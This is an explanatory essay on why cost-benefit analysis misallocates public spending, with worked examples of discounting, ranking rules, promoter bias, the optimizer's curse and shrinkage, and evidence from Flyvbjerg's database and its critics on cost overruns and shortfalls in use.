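# Why cost-benefit analysis can misallocate resources even in organisations experienced in using it

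## How cost-benefit analysis allocates money and where bias enters

Cost-benefit analysis, also called benefit-cost analysis, judges a project by valuing all its gains and costs in money, converting future sums to their present worth and comparing the totals. Governments use it to choose among public investments such as roads, dams and flood defences, and to assess regulations. The French engineer Jules Dupuit worked out much of the theory in the 1840s. Routine use began with the US Flood Control Act of 1936, which made the analysis compulsory for flood projects (Mouter, 2020, *Standard Transport Appraisal Methods*), and the World Bank, the OECD and the United Nations adopted it around 1970. Organisations with half a century or more of practice can still fund the wrong projects, because the method relies on forecasts and prices that people supply, and these can be wrong in ways that practice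 does not correct.

Cost-benefit analysis values a gain at the most its recipients would pay for it and counts a loss as a negative sum. Under the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, a project passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay the compensation. A pound gained by a rich household therefore offsets a pound lost by a poor one unless the analyst adds weights for income, and economists have long argued about whether that is acceptable. The errors described below are narrower, in that they produce wrong results even by the method's own standard.

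### From a list of effects to one number

The analyst first estimates what would happen without the project. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guidance on appraising public spending, calls this comparison case "business as usual" and warns that it does not mean doing nothing, since people and public bodies would go on adapting with the budgets they have. The analyst credits the project only with the differences between this case and what would happen with the project.

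The next step is valuation, which mostly means multiplying a quantity by a price. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a US transport department briefing for applicants to a federal freight and highway grant programme, works through an imaginary railway crossing that a $50 million scheme would replace with a bridge or underpass. Each day 1,000 cars wait there for two minutes on average. At 1.52 people per car, $21.80 per hour and 365 days, the lost time comes to $403,155 a year. Seven people have died at the crossing in ten years. The department values preventing one death at $13.7 million, so preventing deaths at that rate is worth $9.59 million a year, about 96% of the total benefit. Prevented deaths have no market price, so the $13.7 million is a shadow price, a value to society that stands in for a missing or distorted market price.

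Discounting then shrinks future amounts by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. For example, a road might cost 100 now (in millions of any currency) and yield benefits of 8 a year for 30 years, starting next year. At a discount rate of 4%, the first year's 8 is worth 8 ÷ 1.04, or 7.69, today. The thirtieth year's 8 is worth 8 ÷ 1.04³⁰, or 2.47. The benefits over all 30 years are worth 138.3 today, compared with 240 before discounting.

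Three summary measures follow. With Bₜ for the benefits in year t, Cₜ for the costs in year t, and r for the discount rate:

Net present value = Σ Bₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ − Σ Cₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ

Benefit-cost ratio = Σ Bₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ ÷ Σ Cₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ

Economic rate of return = the value of r at which the net present value, at shadow prices, is zero

The road has a net present value of 38.3 and a ratio of 1.38. Its economic rate of return is about 6.9%, the rate at which thirty payments of 8 are worth the 100 they cost. When the spending comes first and the gains afterwards, as here, the three measures always agree on whether to build, because the net present value is above zero when the ratio is above 1 and the rate of return is above the discount rate. They can disagree about which of two projects is better.

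### Who supplies the inputs

Five inputs produced the ratio of 1.38. The table shows who usually supplies each one and how the ratio changes when only that input changes.

| Input | Usual source | Changed assumption | Road's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Promoter | Construction costs 130 | 1.06 |
| Use | Promoter, often through consultants | A quarter fewer users, so benefits of 6 a year | 1.04 |
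| Comparison case | Promoter | 3 of the 8 a year would have come anyway | 0.86 |
| Prices | Ministry or funding agency | Shadow prices 20% lower | 1.11 |
| Discount rate | Finance ministry or funding agency | 7% in place of 4% | 0.99 |

The promoter is the body that proposes the project and gains if it goes ahead. In the American programme, the promoter supplies the cost estimate, the demand forecast and the comparison case. USDOT publishes recommended prices and requires a 7% discount rate, and its economists examine the key assumptions, correct technical errors and test how sensitive the result is to the inputs. Britain divides the work in much the same way, with a Treasury discount rate of 3.5% for the first thirty years. Central bodies therefore control the inputs that all projects share, and promoters control those specific to each project. A wrong price or discount rate affects every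 analysis at once, though it distorts some kinds of project more than others, while a wrong traffic forecast affects one project and does not necessarily mean that other forecasts are wrong.

The comparison case is the hardest of the promoter's three inputs to check because it describes a future that the project is meant to prevent. A second invented example in the USDOT briefing concerns a worn-out bridge that 1,800 cars cross each day and that would cost $6.3 million to replace. The example assumes that without replacement the bridge would close in 2030 and drivers would take a 2.6-mile detour instead of a one-mile crossing, adding about $1.36 million a year in time and running costs. Over an operating period that ends in 2037, the benefit-cost ratio is 1.1. All of the benefit depends on the closure, and if the bridge closed in 2031 instead, with nothing else changed, the ratio would fall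 to 0.95. A reviewer can recount the cars, but the closure date is a judgement made by an applicant who wants the grant. USDOT asks applicants to explain and support the comparison case they choose, and HM Treasury warns that overstating the costs and risks of business as usual makes government action look "unduly attractive".

### Two decision rules, and what misallocation means

An agency can use these measures to make decisions by setting a hurdle and approving every project that clears it. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US aid agency, sets its hurdle at an economic rate of return of 10%, and its *Cost Benefit Analysis Guidelines* require it to report the expected return to Congress before it signs an agreement with a partner government. The road's 6.9% return would fall short. In an agency with no fixed budget, the natural hurdle is a benefit-cost ratio of 1, since the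 benefits of every project above it exceed the costs.

Most agencies have a fixed budget and need to rank projects. In *NPV versus BCR part 1* (Pannell Discussions), the economist David Pannell advises funding separate, unrelated projects in order of benefit-cost ratio until the money runs out. Ranking by net present value can do much worse. Suppose a budget of 100 can fund either the road or five junction repairs that each cost 20 and bring benefits of 30. Ranking by net present value puts the road first, because its 38.3 exceeds the 10 from each repair. Ranking by benefit-cost ratio puts the repairs first, with a ratio of 1.5, and together they yield a net present value of 50 for the same money.

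Ranking projects by net present value per unit of capital has a small flaw when projects are all-or-nothing. In an example from the University of Queensland's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a chapter of an open textbook, project A costs 400 and has a net present value of 550, B costs 500 and has a value of 675, and E costs 100 and has a value of 15. A ranks first, but with a budget of 500, B alone is worth more than A and E together (675 against 565), because choosing A leaves 100 with only a poor project to spend it on. Pannell considers this a minor problem that common sense can solve.

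Agencies also differ over which costs belong in the denominator of the benefit-cost ratio. Pannell argues that only costs drawn from the limited budget belong there, and that costs falling on anyone else should be subtracted from the benefits. HM Treasury's benefit-cost ratio divides by all costs to society, though its separate measure, return on public sector cost, follows Pannell's approach. If the road imposed a further cost of 20 on local businesses, the Treasury's ratio would be 1.15 and Pannell's 1.18. The gap is small here, but one agency's ratio cannot be reliably compared with another agency's hurdle.

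Misallocation means funding one project while another that would actually deliver more for the money goes unfunded, regardless of their estimates. Funding the road in place of the five repairs is misallocation, and it costs society 11.7 in net present value even if the road performs as forecast. Funding a road that delivers far less than forecast is not misallocation if nothing else on the list would have done better. Under a hurdle with no fixed budget, the unfunded alternative is harder to identify, because it is whatever the money would otherwise have paid for, such as another agency's project or the taxpayers' own spending.

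Governments blend the two rules and add judgement. USDOT reserves its top economic rating for projects with a ratio of at least 2.0, and it can select large projects under the programme only if it finds them cost-effective. HM Treasury, by contrast, tells officials not to reject proposals for falling below a threshold, because some benefits have no money value, and not to use ratios to compare proposals with different objectives. Yet its *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* lists "continued over-emphasis" on ratios among the faults it has to correct, and the British transport ministry grades a project as poor if its ratio is under 1.5.

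That last detail comes from the Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026), the report of an expert panel that would give ratios more influence than the Treasury does. The panel found large differences in ratios between the ministry's portfolios, such as road, rail and money for local authorities. It attributed part of the gap to government objectives and read the differences as a sign of lost efficiency. Its reasoning is about projects at the margin of funding. If the last project funded in one portfolio has a ratio of 1.2 and the first to miss out in another has a ratio of 2.5 (invented figures), moving 100 from one to the other adds 130 in benefits, and the strong projects in both portfolios still go ahead. The gain is real only if the two ratios are equally reliable, and a modest error in a marginal project's ratio can change whether it is funded.

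### Equal and unequal bias

The harm from an inflated estimate depends on the decision rule and on the errors in the other estimates. For example, the promoters of three projects, each costing 100, might all inflate their benefit-cost ratios by a factor of 1.3, or by different factors that average 1.3.

| Project | True ratio | Equal inflation | Unequal inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 2.34 (× 1.3) | 2.16 (× 1.2) |
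| B | 1.4 | 1.82 (× 1.3) | 1.40 (× 1.0) |
| C | 0.9 | 1.17 (× 1.3) | 1.53 (× 1.7) |

If all benefit estimates are inflated equally, the projects still rank A, B, C, so an agency with a budget of 200 funds A and B, as it would have with accurate figures. The two projects deliver 320 instead of the estimated 416, but no other use of the 200 would have returned more. An agency that approves every project with an estimated benefit-cost ratio above 1 does worse, because it also funds C, which costs 100 and returns 90.

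When the estimates are inflated unequally, C overtakes B. The agency with 200 to spend now funds A and C, and receives 270 when it could have received 320. B, the only project whose promoter told the truth, gets nothing. The hurdle doesn't prevent this, because C now clears it more easily.

The average error is the same in both cases, so an agency cannot tell from the average how much misallocation it suffers. Correcting for the average does not help much either. Dividing the last column by 1.3 gives 1.66 for A, 1.08 for B and 1.18 for C, which leaves C ahead of B and still over the hurdle. The Department for Transport panel likewise regards standard allowances for optimism bias, the sincere tendency to underestimate cost and time and to overestimate benefits, as "of little value" unless they accurately reflect differences between projects.

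Inflating all benefits by the same proportion can still distort rankings when an agency is choosing between versions of one project. Building one version rules out the others, so the correct rule is to choose the one with the highest net present value. Suppose the road has a wider version that costs 200 and brings benefits of 230. The narrow road has the higher net present value, 38 against 30. If both sets of benefits are inflated by a factor of 1.3, the wide road comes out ahead, 99 against 80. A uniform bias therefore favours bigger designs even where it leaves the list of funded schemes unchanged. The design stage also gets less scrutiny. Witnesses told the panel that promoters rarely carry more than one option through to full appraisal, and that economic assessment tends to arrive too late to shape the design.

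### Why experience need not correct the estimates

Even an organisation that has made such estimates for decades can learn which of them to distrust only by finding out what happened. An analyst who forecasts the road's cost can check the forecast within a few years. The forecast of 8 a year takes thirty years to test in full, and HM Treasury's standard horizon for infrastructure is sixty. By then the analyst has moved on, and many things other than the road have affected traffic.

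MCC revises its estimated returns when each country programme closes, which is more than many agencies do. The final costs are known by then, but the returns are still forecasts. Ospina and Block, two members of MCC's economics staff, explained when discussing the figures to the end of 2015 that the benefits of most projects may begin only after the programme closes. In the following year's report, they found that roughly three-quarters of projects had a lower estimated return at closing than at the start.

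Old cost information can persist for the same reason. Witnesses told the British panel that some promoters had based cost estimates on extremely outdated data. These cases show that the failure happens in an experienced ministry, but the panel did not count them, so they do not show how common it is. The panel recommended more evaluation of finished projects, including when and why they fall short of or exceed their appraisals.

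Experienced analysts also learn which inputs affect the result most. To lift the road's ratio from 1.38 to 2.0, an analyst could raise the benefits by 45%, but a reviewer would probably notice. Cutting the cost by 15% and raising the benefits by 23% has the same effect, and each change is easier to defend than the single large one. A skilled analyst with an honest brief uses this knowledge to find the assumptions that most need checking, but one whose client needs a ratio of 2.0 can use it to find those that are easiest to adjust, and the spreadsheet won't show which of the two happened.

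Reviewers may be less well equipped than promoters. Consultants do much of the work in British transport appraisal, and the panel reported that their clients sometimes lack the capacity to specify what they need or to judge what they receive. It also saw an incentive for promoters and consultants to do too much analysis, so as to pre-empt every possible criticism and get a scheme funded. A long appraisal that answers every likely objection shows that its writers can anticipate reviewers' criticisms, but not necessarily that they understand the traffic.

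## Why the chosen projects disappoint even when estimates are honest

Even if none of an agency's estimates were slanted, the projects it chose would deliver less than forecast on average. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that it follows from choosing the option with the highest estimate.

Suppose ten road schemes each have a true benefit-cost ratio of 1.0. Honest analysts estimate each ratio separately, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.3. Most of the estimates will fall between 0.7 and 1.3, and they will average about 1.0, but the highest of the ten will average 1.46. An agency that funds the scheme with the highest estimate will therefore expect, on average, benefits of 146 for each 100 it spends, but will get 100.

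The shortfall grows with the number of options considered. Smith and Winkler calculated it for equally good options, in standard deviations of the estimating error. Their figures, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), are 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. An agency that diligently considers many alternatives should therefore expect a bigger disappointment than one that considers only two.

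### Why the highest estimate is too high

The chosen project's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best project, because otherwise the agency would have chosen the best one. The chosen project's true value is no higher than the best project's. So the chosen project is overestimated by at least as much as the best one. Because the estimates are honest, the overestimate on the best project averages zero. The average overestimate on the chosen project is therefore at least zero, and it is above zero whenever errors can change which project comes first.

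Real differences between projects reduce the problem. If three projects have true values one standard deviation of error apart, the best one gets the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the expected overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper gave 0.22 for this case, but they corrected the figure in 2007 after a consultant pointed out an error in their simulation. The corrected overestimates are larger throughout the range and shrink more slowly as the differences between projects grow.

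Errors that all the estimates share do less harm than independent ones. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each as likely to be overestimated as underestimated by some fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the agency will pick that option. If both estimates always have the same error, the chance is 50% and the average error on the chosen option is zero. In cost-benefit analysis, most of the curse therefore probably comes from the promoters' own forecasts, even when the promoters are honest, rather than from the centrally set prices and discount rate, which all the estimates share.

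Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, in which the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million.

### Pulling estimates toward the average

Smith and Winkler's correction is to treat an estimate as one piece of evidence and combine it with what the agency already knew about projects of that kind. If true values and errors both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the calculation is short:

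Expected true ratio = average + w × (estimate − average)

w = variance of true ratios ÷ (variance of true ratios + variance of errors)

Variance is the standard deviation squared. When errors are small compared with the real differences between projects, the weight w is close to 1 and the estimate barely changes. As errors grow relative to those differences, w falls towards 0 and the best guess moves towards the average for that kind of project. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage.

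Suppose two new projects, A and B, come from a class whose true benefit-cost ratios average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. B's estimate is higher than A's but less reliable.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated ratio | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Standard deviation of error | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Weight w | 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5 | 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2 |
| Expected true ratio | 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.40 | 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 |

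An agency that ranks projects by their raw estimates funds B and can expect 22 less in benefits for every 100 it spends than if it had funded A. B would need an estimated ratio of 3.0 to match A's expected return.

The same thing happens across a whole programme. Suppose an agency has many projects of both sorts, equally good on average, and approves those with an estimated ratio above 1.5. About 12% of the projects with A's small errors pass, against 23% of those with B's large ones. The approved projects with small errors have an average estimated ratio of 1.71 and an average true ratio of 1.35, while those with large errors average 1.89 and 1.18. Selection on raw estimates thus favours the projects with the least accurate estimates, and their high estimated ratios make them look like the strongest in the programme.

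In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated this for a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programmes. The estimates for half the programmes had errors four times as large as those for the other half, while true effects had the same spread in both groups. Over ten thousand runs, ranking on raw estimates picked a badly measured programme 93% of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. Ignoring the badly measured half saved nearly twice as many lives, and ranking on shrunk estimates did better still.

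Shrinkage also generally improves choices, as long as the assumed averages and spreads are right. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's work, gives a short proof. The shrunk estimate is the project's expected true value given the evidence, so choosing the project with the highest shrunk estimate does at least as well on average as any other rule using the same evidence.

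When every estimate is equally uncertain and the projects belong to one class, shrinkage moves all the estimates toward the class average by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. The agency is then disappointed, but it has funded the right projects given what it knew. In *Valuing Winners*, which covers experiments that compare several treatments, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish overestimating the winner from "regret", the value lost by choosing something other than the best. Across their simulations, no single correction gave the best estimate of the winner's value, but the uncorrected averages worked best for picking the winner. Their treatments had equal sample sizes and so roughly equal errors, whereas the errors for road and rail schemes may differ.

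An agency that accepts every project above a hurdle can choose bad projects even when all its estimates are equally uncertain. If a class of projects has an average true benefit-cost ratio of 0.8, and the weight w given to a project's own estimate rather than the class average is 0.5, a project with an estimated ratio of 1.1 has an expected true ratio of 0.95. It passes a hurdle of 1, but its costs will probably exceed its benefits.

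### Deception or selection?

The curse bears on a long-running debate about why public works cost more and carry less traffic than forecast. Bent Flyvbjerg, who researches large projects, argued in *Survival of the Unfittest* (2009) that promoters' incentives explain the pattern. Part of his argument was that honest errors should scatter more evenly around zero, whereas actual forecasts usually underestimate costs and overestimate benefits.

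Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, replied that even honest errors make the forecasts for selected projects too optimistic. In their model, each candidate project has a true payoff and a forecast equal to that payoff plus noise. A decision-maker tends to approve projects whose forecasts exceed a threshold, though other considerations also play a part. Researchers see outcomes only for approved projects, which turn out worse than forecast on average because overestimates make approval more likely. Raising the threshold widens the gap between forecast and outcome, so an agency that responds to disappointing results by demanding a higher benefit-cost ratio will see a larger shortfall next time, even though the projects it funds will be better.

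Eliasson and Fosgerau tested how large the effect could be, using the 461 road and rail schemes that competed for a place in Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and selected the 100 schemes with the highest resulting benefit-cost ratios. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, costs overran and benefits fell short by about 15% on average. At 50%, they did so by around 30%. When only one scheme in ten was selected, a standard deviation of 40% led to costs being underestimated by almost 40%. A survey of 21 earlier studies had found average overruns of between 0% and 50%, so selection alone could account for much of what researchers have observed.

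The selected schemes still had a much higher average ratio than a random draw, and that average fell only slowly as the errors grew. The simulation probably overstates how well the method works, because the official Swedish ratios were themselves estimates. Part of their spread was error, and an exaggerated spread makes good schemes easier to identify. For the same reason, the simulated overruns are probably too small.

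The key assumption in Eliasson and Fosgerau's model, that forecast errors average zero across all candidates, is too weak to guarantee their result. Forecasts that an analyst has already shrunk by the formula above also meet that condition, yet projects chosen on them perform as forecast on average. The result does hold if forecasts are right on average for projects of any given true payoff, which is how Smith and Winkler define an unbiased estimate. An experienced analyst who tempers a surprisingly good figure before submitting it is therefore already removing some of the curse.

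Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence of deception by promoters, but they argue that an average overrun among completed projects cannot prove it. Deception and selection can also operate together. *Decision System Engineering* notes that when options carry different biases, the choice of winner depends on bias as well as noise, so the winner's curse adds to the effect of deliberate inflation.

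Records of rejected projects could separate the two explanations. If forecasts are honest, the errors across all candidates average zero, and the rejected projects are, on average, better than they looked. If promoters inflate their forecasts, the forecasts across all candidates are too high on average. But nobody can observe the traffic on an unbuilt road, and Eliasson and Fosgerau had no such data. They offer a test that uses only completed projects. If selection explains the overestimates, they should shrink as the true payoff rises, because a poor project needs an overestimate to be chosen and an excellent one does not. Deception could produce the same pattern if promoters of weak projects inflate their forecasts the most, so finding the pattern would not rule out deception.

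A fresh estimate made after approval would be more informative. The 2019 blog post shows that if an agency chooses projects using one honest estimate and forecasts from a second, independent one, the average surprise is zero. So a project that overruns its second estimate as badly as its first has some problem other than selection at approval. Most of the evidence on overruns uses the first kind of estimate. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) measures overruns from the budget at the decision to build, to find out how well informed the decision-makers were. That baseline suits the paper's purpose but is also the most exposed to selection. The paper argues that the root cause of overruns is behavioural bias, and rejects explanations based on error and randomness.

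### When the argument weakens

The optimizer's curse can explain an error in a forecast only if that forecast influenced which project was chosen. Eliasson and Fosgerau cite studies from Sweden, Britain and Norway in which costs and benefits affected which schemes governments picked, and others from Sweden and Norway in which the benefit-cost ratio had little or no influence. They argue that predicted cost nearly always matters because money is scarce, and that many ideas drop out before anyone publishes an appraisal. Selection is therefore a stronger explanation for cost overruns than for traffic that falls below forecast.

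A more practical weakness of the correction is that it requires the spread of true values, which agencies seldom know. From a list of estimates, they can calculate only the combined spread of true values and errors. If estimated ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, the true ratios might have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the errors 0.3, or the other way round. With an average of 1.0, an estimate of 1.8 shrinks to 1.51 in the first case and 1.29 in the second, and only the first would clear a hurdle of 1.5.

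Recent work avoids this problem where the size of the errors is known. *Optimal Policy Choices Under Uncertainty* (Moon, 2025) considers a government that can shift small amounts of spending between many policies. It uses the published estimates for all of them to infer how widely the true benefits and costs vary, then shrinks the estimates accordingly. Across 127 policies, spending rules based on the shrunk estimates raised estimated welfare, while a rule based on the raw estimates lowered it. The method relies on standard errors, which statistical studies of existing policies report. An appraisal of an unbuilt road typically has a central benefit-cost ratio and some sensitivity tests, neither of which measures how far such forecasts usually miss.

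Shrinkage is even harder to apply well in small programmes. Berman and colleagues warn that the estimated spread is unreliable when there are few options, and that shrinkage can mark down an option that really is far better than the rest. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) proposes a correction for experiments and tests it with a wrongly assumed spread, with more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and with hidden selection. Hidden selection is usual in public investment, where promoters and officials discard most ideas before the formal list is drawn up.

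The charity evaluator GiveWell, which ranks programmes by cost-effectiveness, makes no explicit correction for the curse, partly because of these difficulties. According to titotal, it instead scrutinises its leading candidates closely and discounts for particular weaknesses in the evidence. For example, it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes largely from follow-ups to a single experiment. Adding a general correction would penalise the same lucky trial result twice. But titotal doubts that scrutiny alone is enough, since a programme that remains much more uncertain than its rivals after equal scrutiny is still more likely to rank first by mistake.

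## Optimistic forecasts of cost and use

Selecting projects by their forecasts leads to disappointing results even when nobody slants the forecasts. Many forecasts are also too optimistic before any project is selected, because of how planners make them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this error the planning fallacy in the 1970s. A planner usually starts from the project's own plan, lists the stages, estimates the time and cost of each, and adds them up. The total is accurate only if no stage fails. The planner also leaves out the record of similar projects, whose final costs include whatever went wrong.

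The error can be large even if no single guess is bad. Suppose the road from the earlier examples, with its forecast cost of 100, has ten stages that cost 10 each if all goes well. Each stage has an independent one-in-five chance of trouble that raises its cost to 15. Trouble is unlikely at any one stage, but the chance that all ten go smoothly is only 11%, and the average cost of such a road is 110. The planner has mistaken the lowest possible cost for the expected one. Real plans also omit problems that nobody thought of, which raises the average further.

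After an overrun, managers tend to blame the problems that arose during the project rather than the forecast. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) describe a chief executive who blamed the overrun on a high-speed rail line on slow construction, unexpected ground conditions and rising prices. They told him that optimism had caused all three. His company had assumed it could build years faster than is usual for such lines, had investigated the ground too little, and had expected steady prices although past prices had swung widely. Almost any overrun can easily be attributed to optimism afterwards, so the diagnosis is more convincing if forecasts err in the same direction across many projects.

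The planning fallacy originally referred to people's tendency to underestimate how long tasks take. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, extend it to costs and benefits, since a planner who overlooks obstacles may also overestimate how many people will use the result. They suspect that sincere and deliberate optimism are often mixed, because people readily believe figures that suit their hopes.

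### The record of 2,062 projects

Flyvbjerg and Bester collected forecasts and outcomes for 2,062 public investments of eight types in 104 countries. The data run from 1927 to 2013 and come mostly from the United States and Europe. They divided actual construction cost by forecast construction cost, with inflation removed. They measured benefits by dividing actual use, such as traffic or power generated, by forecast use in the first year of operation or the nearest year with data. They used the forecasts that existed when officials decided to build. They had cost data for 1,603 projects and use data for 786, but both for only 327.

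The last column of the table divides the cost figure by the use figure to show how much the two forecasts together would inflate a benefit-cost ratio.

| Project type | Actual ÷ forecast cost (projects) | Actual ÷ forecast use (projects) | Implied overstatement of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 (243) | 0.89 (84) | 120% |
| Bus rapid transit | 1.41 (6) | 0.42 (4) | 236% |
| Rail | 1.40 (264) | 0.66 (74) | 112% |
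| Tunnels | 1.36 (48) | 0.81 (23) | 68% |
| Power plants | 1.36 (100) | 0.94 (23) | 45% |
| Buildings | 1.36 (24) | 0.99 (20) | 37% |
| Bridges | 1.32 (49) | 0.96 (26) | 38% |
| Roads | 1.24 (869) | 0.96 (532) | 29% |

On average, forecasters did not overestimate cost or underestimate use for any type of project. Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that forecast benefit-cost ratios are too high by between about 50% and 200%, depending on the type, and that such analysis is "worse than worthless" because officials think it informs them. The table shows a wider range and often smaller overestimates. The overestimate is below 50% for four of the eight types, including roads, which make up more than half of the projects with cost data. The highest figure is based on a handful of bus schemes. Selection also explains some of the pattern, as Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge.

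Cost errors have a very long tail. Their kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values dominate, is 724, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. A few projects with enormous overruns therefore raise the averages, and most projects probably did better than the average for their type.

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1967, from eleven development projects, that optimistic forecasts need not be a concern. He held that planners underestimate their own ingenuity as well as the difficulties, so unexpected benefits make up for unexpected costs. He called this the Hiding Hand because it hides obstacles that would otherwise have deterred planners. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested the idea on the 327 projects with data on both costs and use. Costs averaged 1.53 times the forecast and use 0.89 times, and in 78% of cases any extra use was not enough to offset the overrun. Denmark's Great Belt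 bridge was an exception, costing 45% more than forecast but bringing 90% more benefits. Replying to critics in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand* (2018), Flyvbjerg accepted that such cases exist but held that they are not typical.

Forecasts did not visibly improve with long practice. Among 1,271 projects with a known opening year, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found no trend in cost overruns between 1927 and 2011, while use fell further below forecast by about 0.5% a year. Overruns did shrink by about 0.5% a year in the smaller sample of 327 projects, but they considered the larger sample more reliable.

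### Which average applies to the road

Across the whole sample, the ratio of actual to forecast averages 1.43 for cost and 0.83 for use. If the forecasts for the road were wrong by the same ratios, it would cost 143 and bring benefits of 6.64 a year, worth 114.8 today. Its benefit-cost ratio would fall from 1.38 to 0.80 and its economic rate of return from 6.9% to about 2.3%. Society would lose 28.2 by building the road, whereas the appraisal had predicted a gain of 38.3.

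That result depends on how the projects are averaged. The averages of 1.43 and 0.83 give each project type equal weight, so six bus schemes count as much as 869 roads. If every project has equal weight, the averages are 1.39 and 0.94, and the road's ratio is 0.94. The averages for roads alone give a ratio of 1.07, so an agency that applied the all-project correction would reject a road that the record of past roads supports building.

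Rail and road forecasts differ enough in their errors to change which project ranks first. Suppose a ministry must choose between a railway with a forecast benefit-cost ratio of 2.0 and a road with a forecast ratio of 1.5. If each has the average errors of its type, the actual ratios will be 0.94 for the railway and 1.16 for the road, so ranking by the forecasts would fund the wrong project.

### From first-year use to benefits

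All these calculations treat a shortfall in first-year use as an equal shortfall in lifetime benefits. The economist Timo Välilä disputes this step in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database* (2024). He points out that the data contain construction cost and first-year use but no money value for benefits. They can therefore show that projects cost more and were used less than expected, but not that they were expensive and little used.

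He sets out seven conditions under which the errors in the data would equal the errors in a benefit-cost ratio:

- The project costs nothing to operate and maintain.
- It has no effects outside the market, such as noise or the economic drag of the taxes that fund it.
- Market prices equal shadow prices.
- Users' benefits all come from use and are proportional to it.
- The percentage error in users' benefits equals the percentage error in use.
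- Use stays at its first-year level for the project's whole life, or benefits grow just fast enough to cancel the discounting.
- The project brings no wider benefits, such as development around a new station.

Operating costs and wider benefits can exist if they happen to cancel out, but few real projects meet the whole list.

Some of these conditions can fail with little effect on the result. Suppose the road needs upkeep of 1 a year, which the planners forecast correctly. Its forecast ratio is then 1.18 and its actual ratio, with the all-type errors, is 0.72. The forecast ratio is 65% too high, compared with 72% when upkeep is zero. Flyvbjerg and Bester argue that wider benefits should be roughly proportional to traffic, so that overestimating one means overestimating the other.

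The assumption that benefits are proportional to traffic is harder to defend on a congested road. Each extra car slows the rest, so traffic above forecast can leave drivers with less relief from congestion than planners promised, while traffic below forecast can mean a faster journey for those who use the road. The same percentage error in traffic can therefore produce quite different errors in benefits.

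Evidence is mixed on whether first-year shortfalls in use persist. Flyvbjerg and Bester report that projects with low first-year use tend to stay below forecast. They cite the Channel Tunnel, which, more than five years after opening, carried 45% of the passengers forecast for its opening year. In Norway, Welde and Odeck (2011), in *Do Planners Get it Right?*, found that traffic on 25 toll roads averaged 2.5% below forecast in the first year and 2.3% above it in the fifth, although only 19 of the roads had fifth-year data. First-year traffic on individual roads ranged from 35% below forecast to 45% above.

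A project that has overrun its budget might still cost more than it is worth even if traffic recovers fully. Suppose traffic on the example road starts 17% below forecast and grows by 2% a year until it reaches the forecast level in year 11. The benefit-cost ratio is then 0.92, compared with 0.80 if traffic stays 17% below forecast. It is still below 1 because the road costs 143, and its benefits would be only 138.3 even if traffic matched the forecast from the start.

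By contrast, traffic on the 25 toll-free Norwegian roads that Welde and Odeck examined averaged 19% above forecast. They suggest that the planners' models left out the extra trips a better road encourages and assumed too little growth in national traffic. Planners used a different model for toll roads, and those forecasts got closer scrutiny because a shortfall could bankrupt the toll company. If benefits rose in step with traffic, a toll-free road with this error and the average road cost overrun of 24% would have a benefit-cost ratio of 1.33, close to the forecast 1.38. Welde and Odeck note that forecasts that are too low can also misallocate money, by leading officials to pass over good projects. Optimism about use is therefore common but not universal, and it is much stronger for railways than for roads.

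### Projects that overran and still paid

A project can miss its forecasts badly and still be worth more than it cost, if its forecast benefits exceeded its forecast costs by enough. Välilä used simulations to see how often that might happen. He set actual cost at 1.43 times forecast, actual use at 0.83 times forecast, and project life at 25 years. He then drew the forecast first-year benefit at random from between 10% and 50% of forecast cost, and the discount rate from between 4% and 10%. Net present value was negative in 12.5% of 1,000 draws. With the errors for bus rapid transit, the project type with the worst errors, it was negative in 49%.

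These shares come from invented cases rather than real projects, and they depend heavily on the assumed range of benefits. At a discount rate of 4%, a first-year benefit of 10% of cost implies a forecast ratio of 1.56, and one of 50% implies a ratio of 7.8, which few promoters would need to exaggerate. The example road, at 8%, falls below the range. If the range ran from 5% to 20%, with everything else the same, about two-thirds of the average projects would lose value. Välilä calls his end points "to some extent arbitrary" and accepts that large projects with long lives may fall below 10%.

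He also mistook 1.43 and 0.83 for the averages weighted by project. Using the correct averages, 1.39 and 0.94, would lower his 12.5% figure to about 7%.

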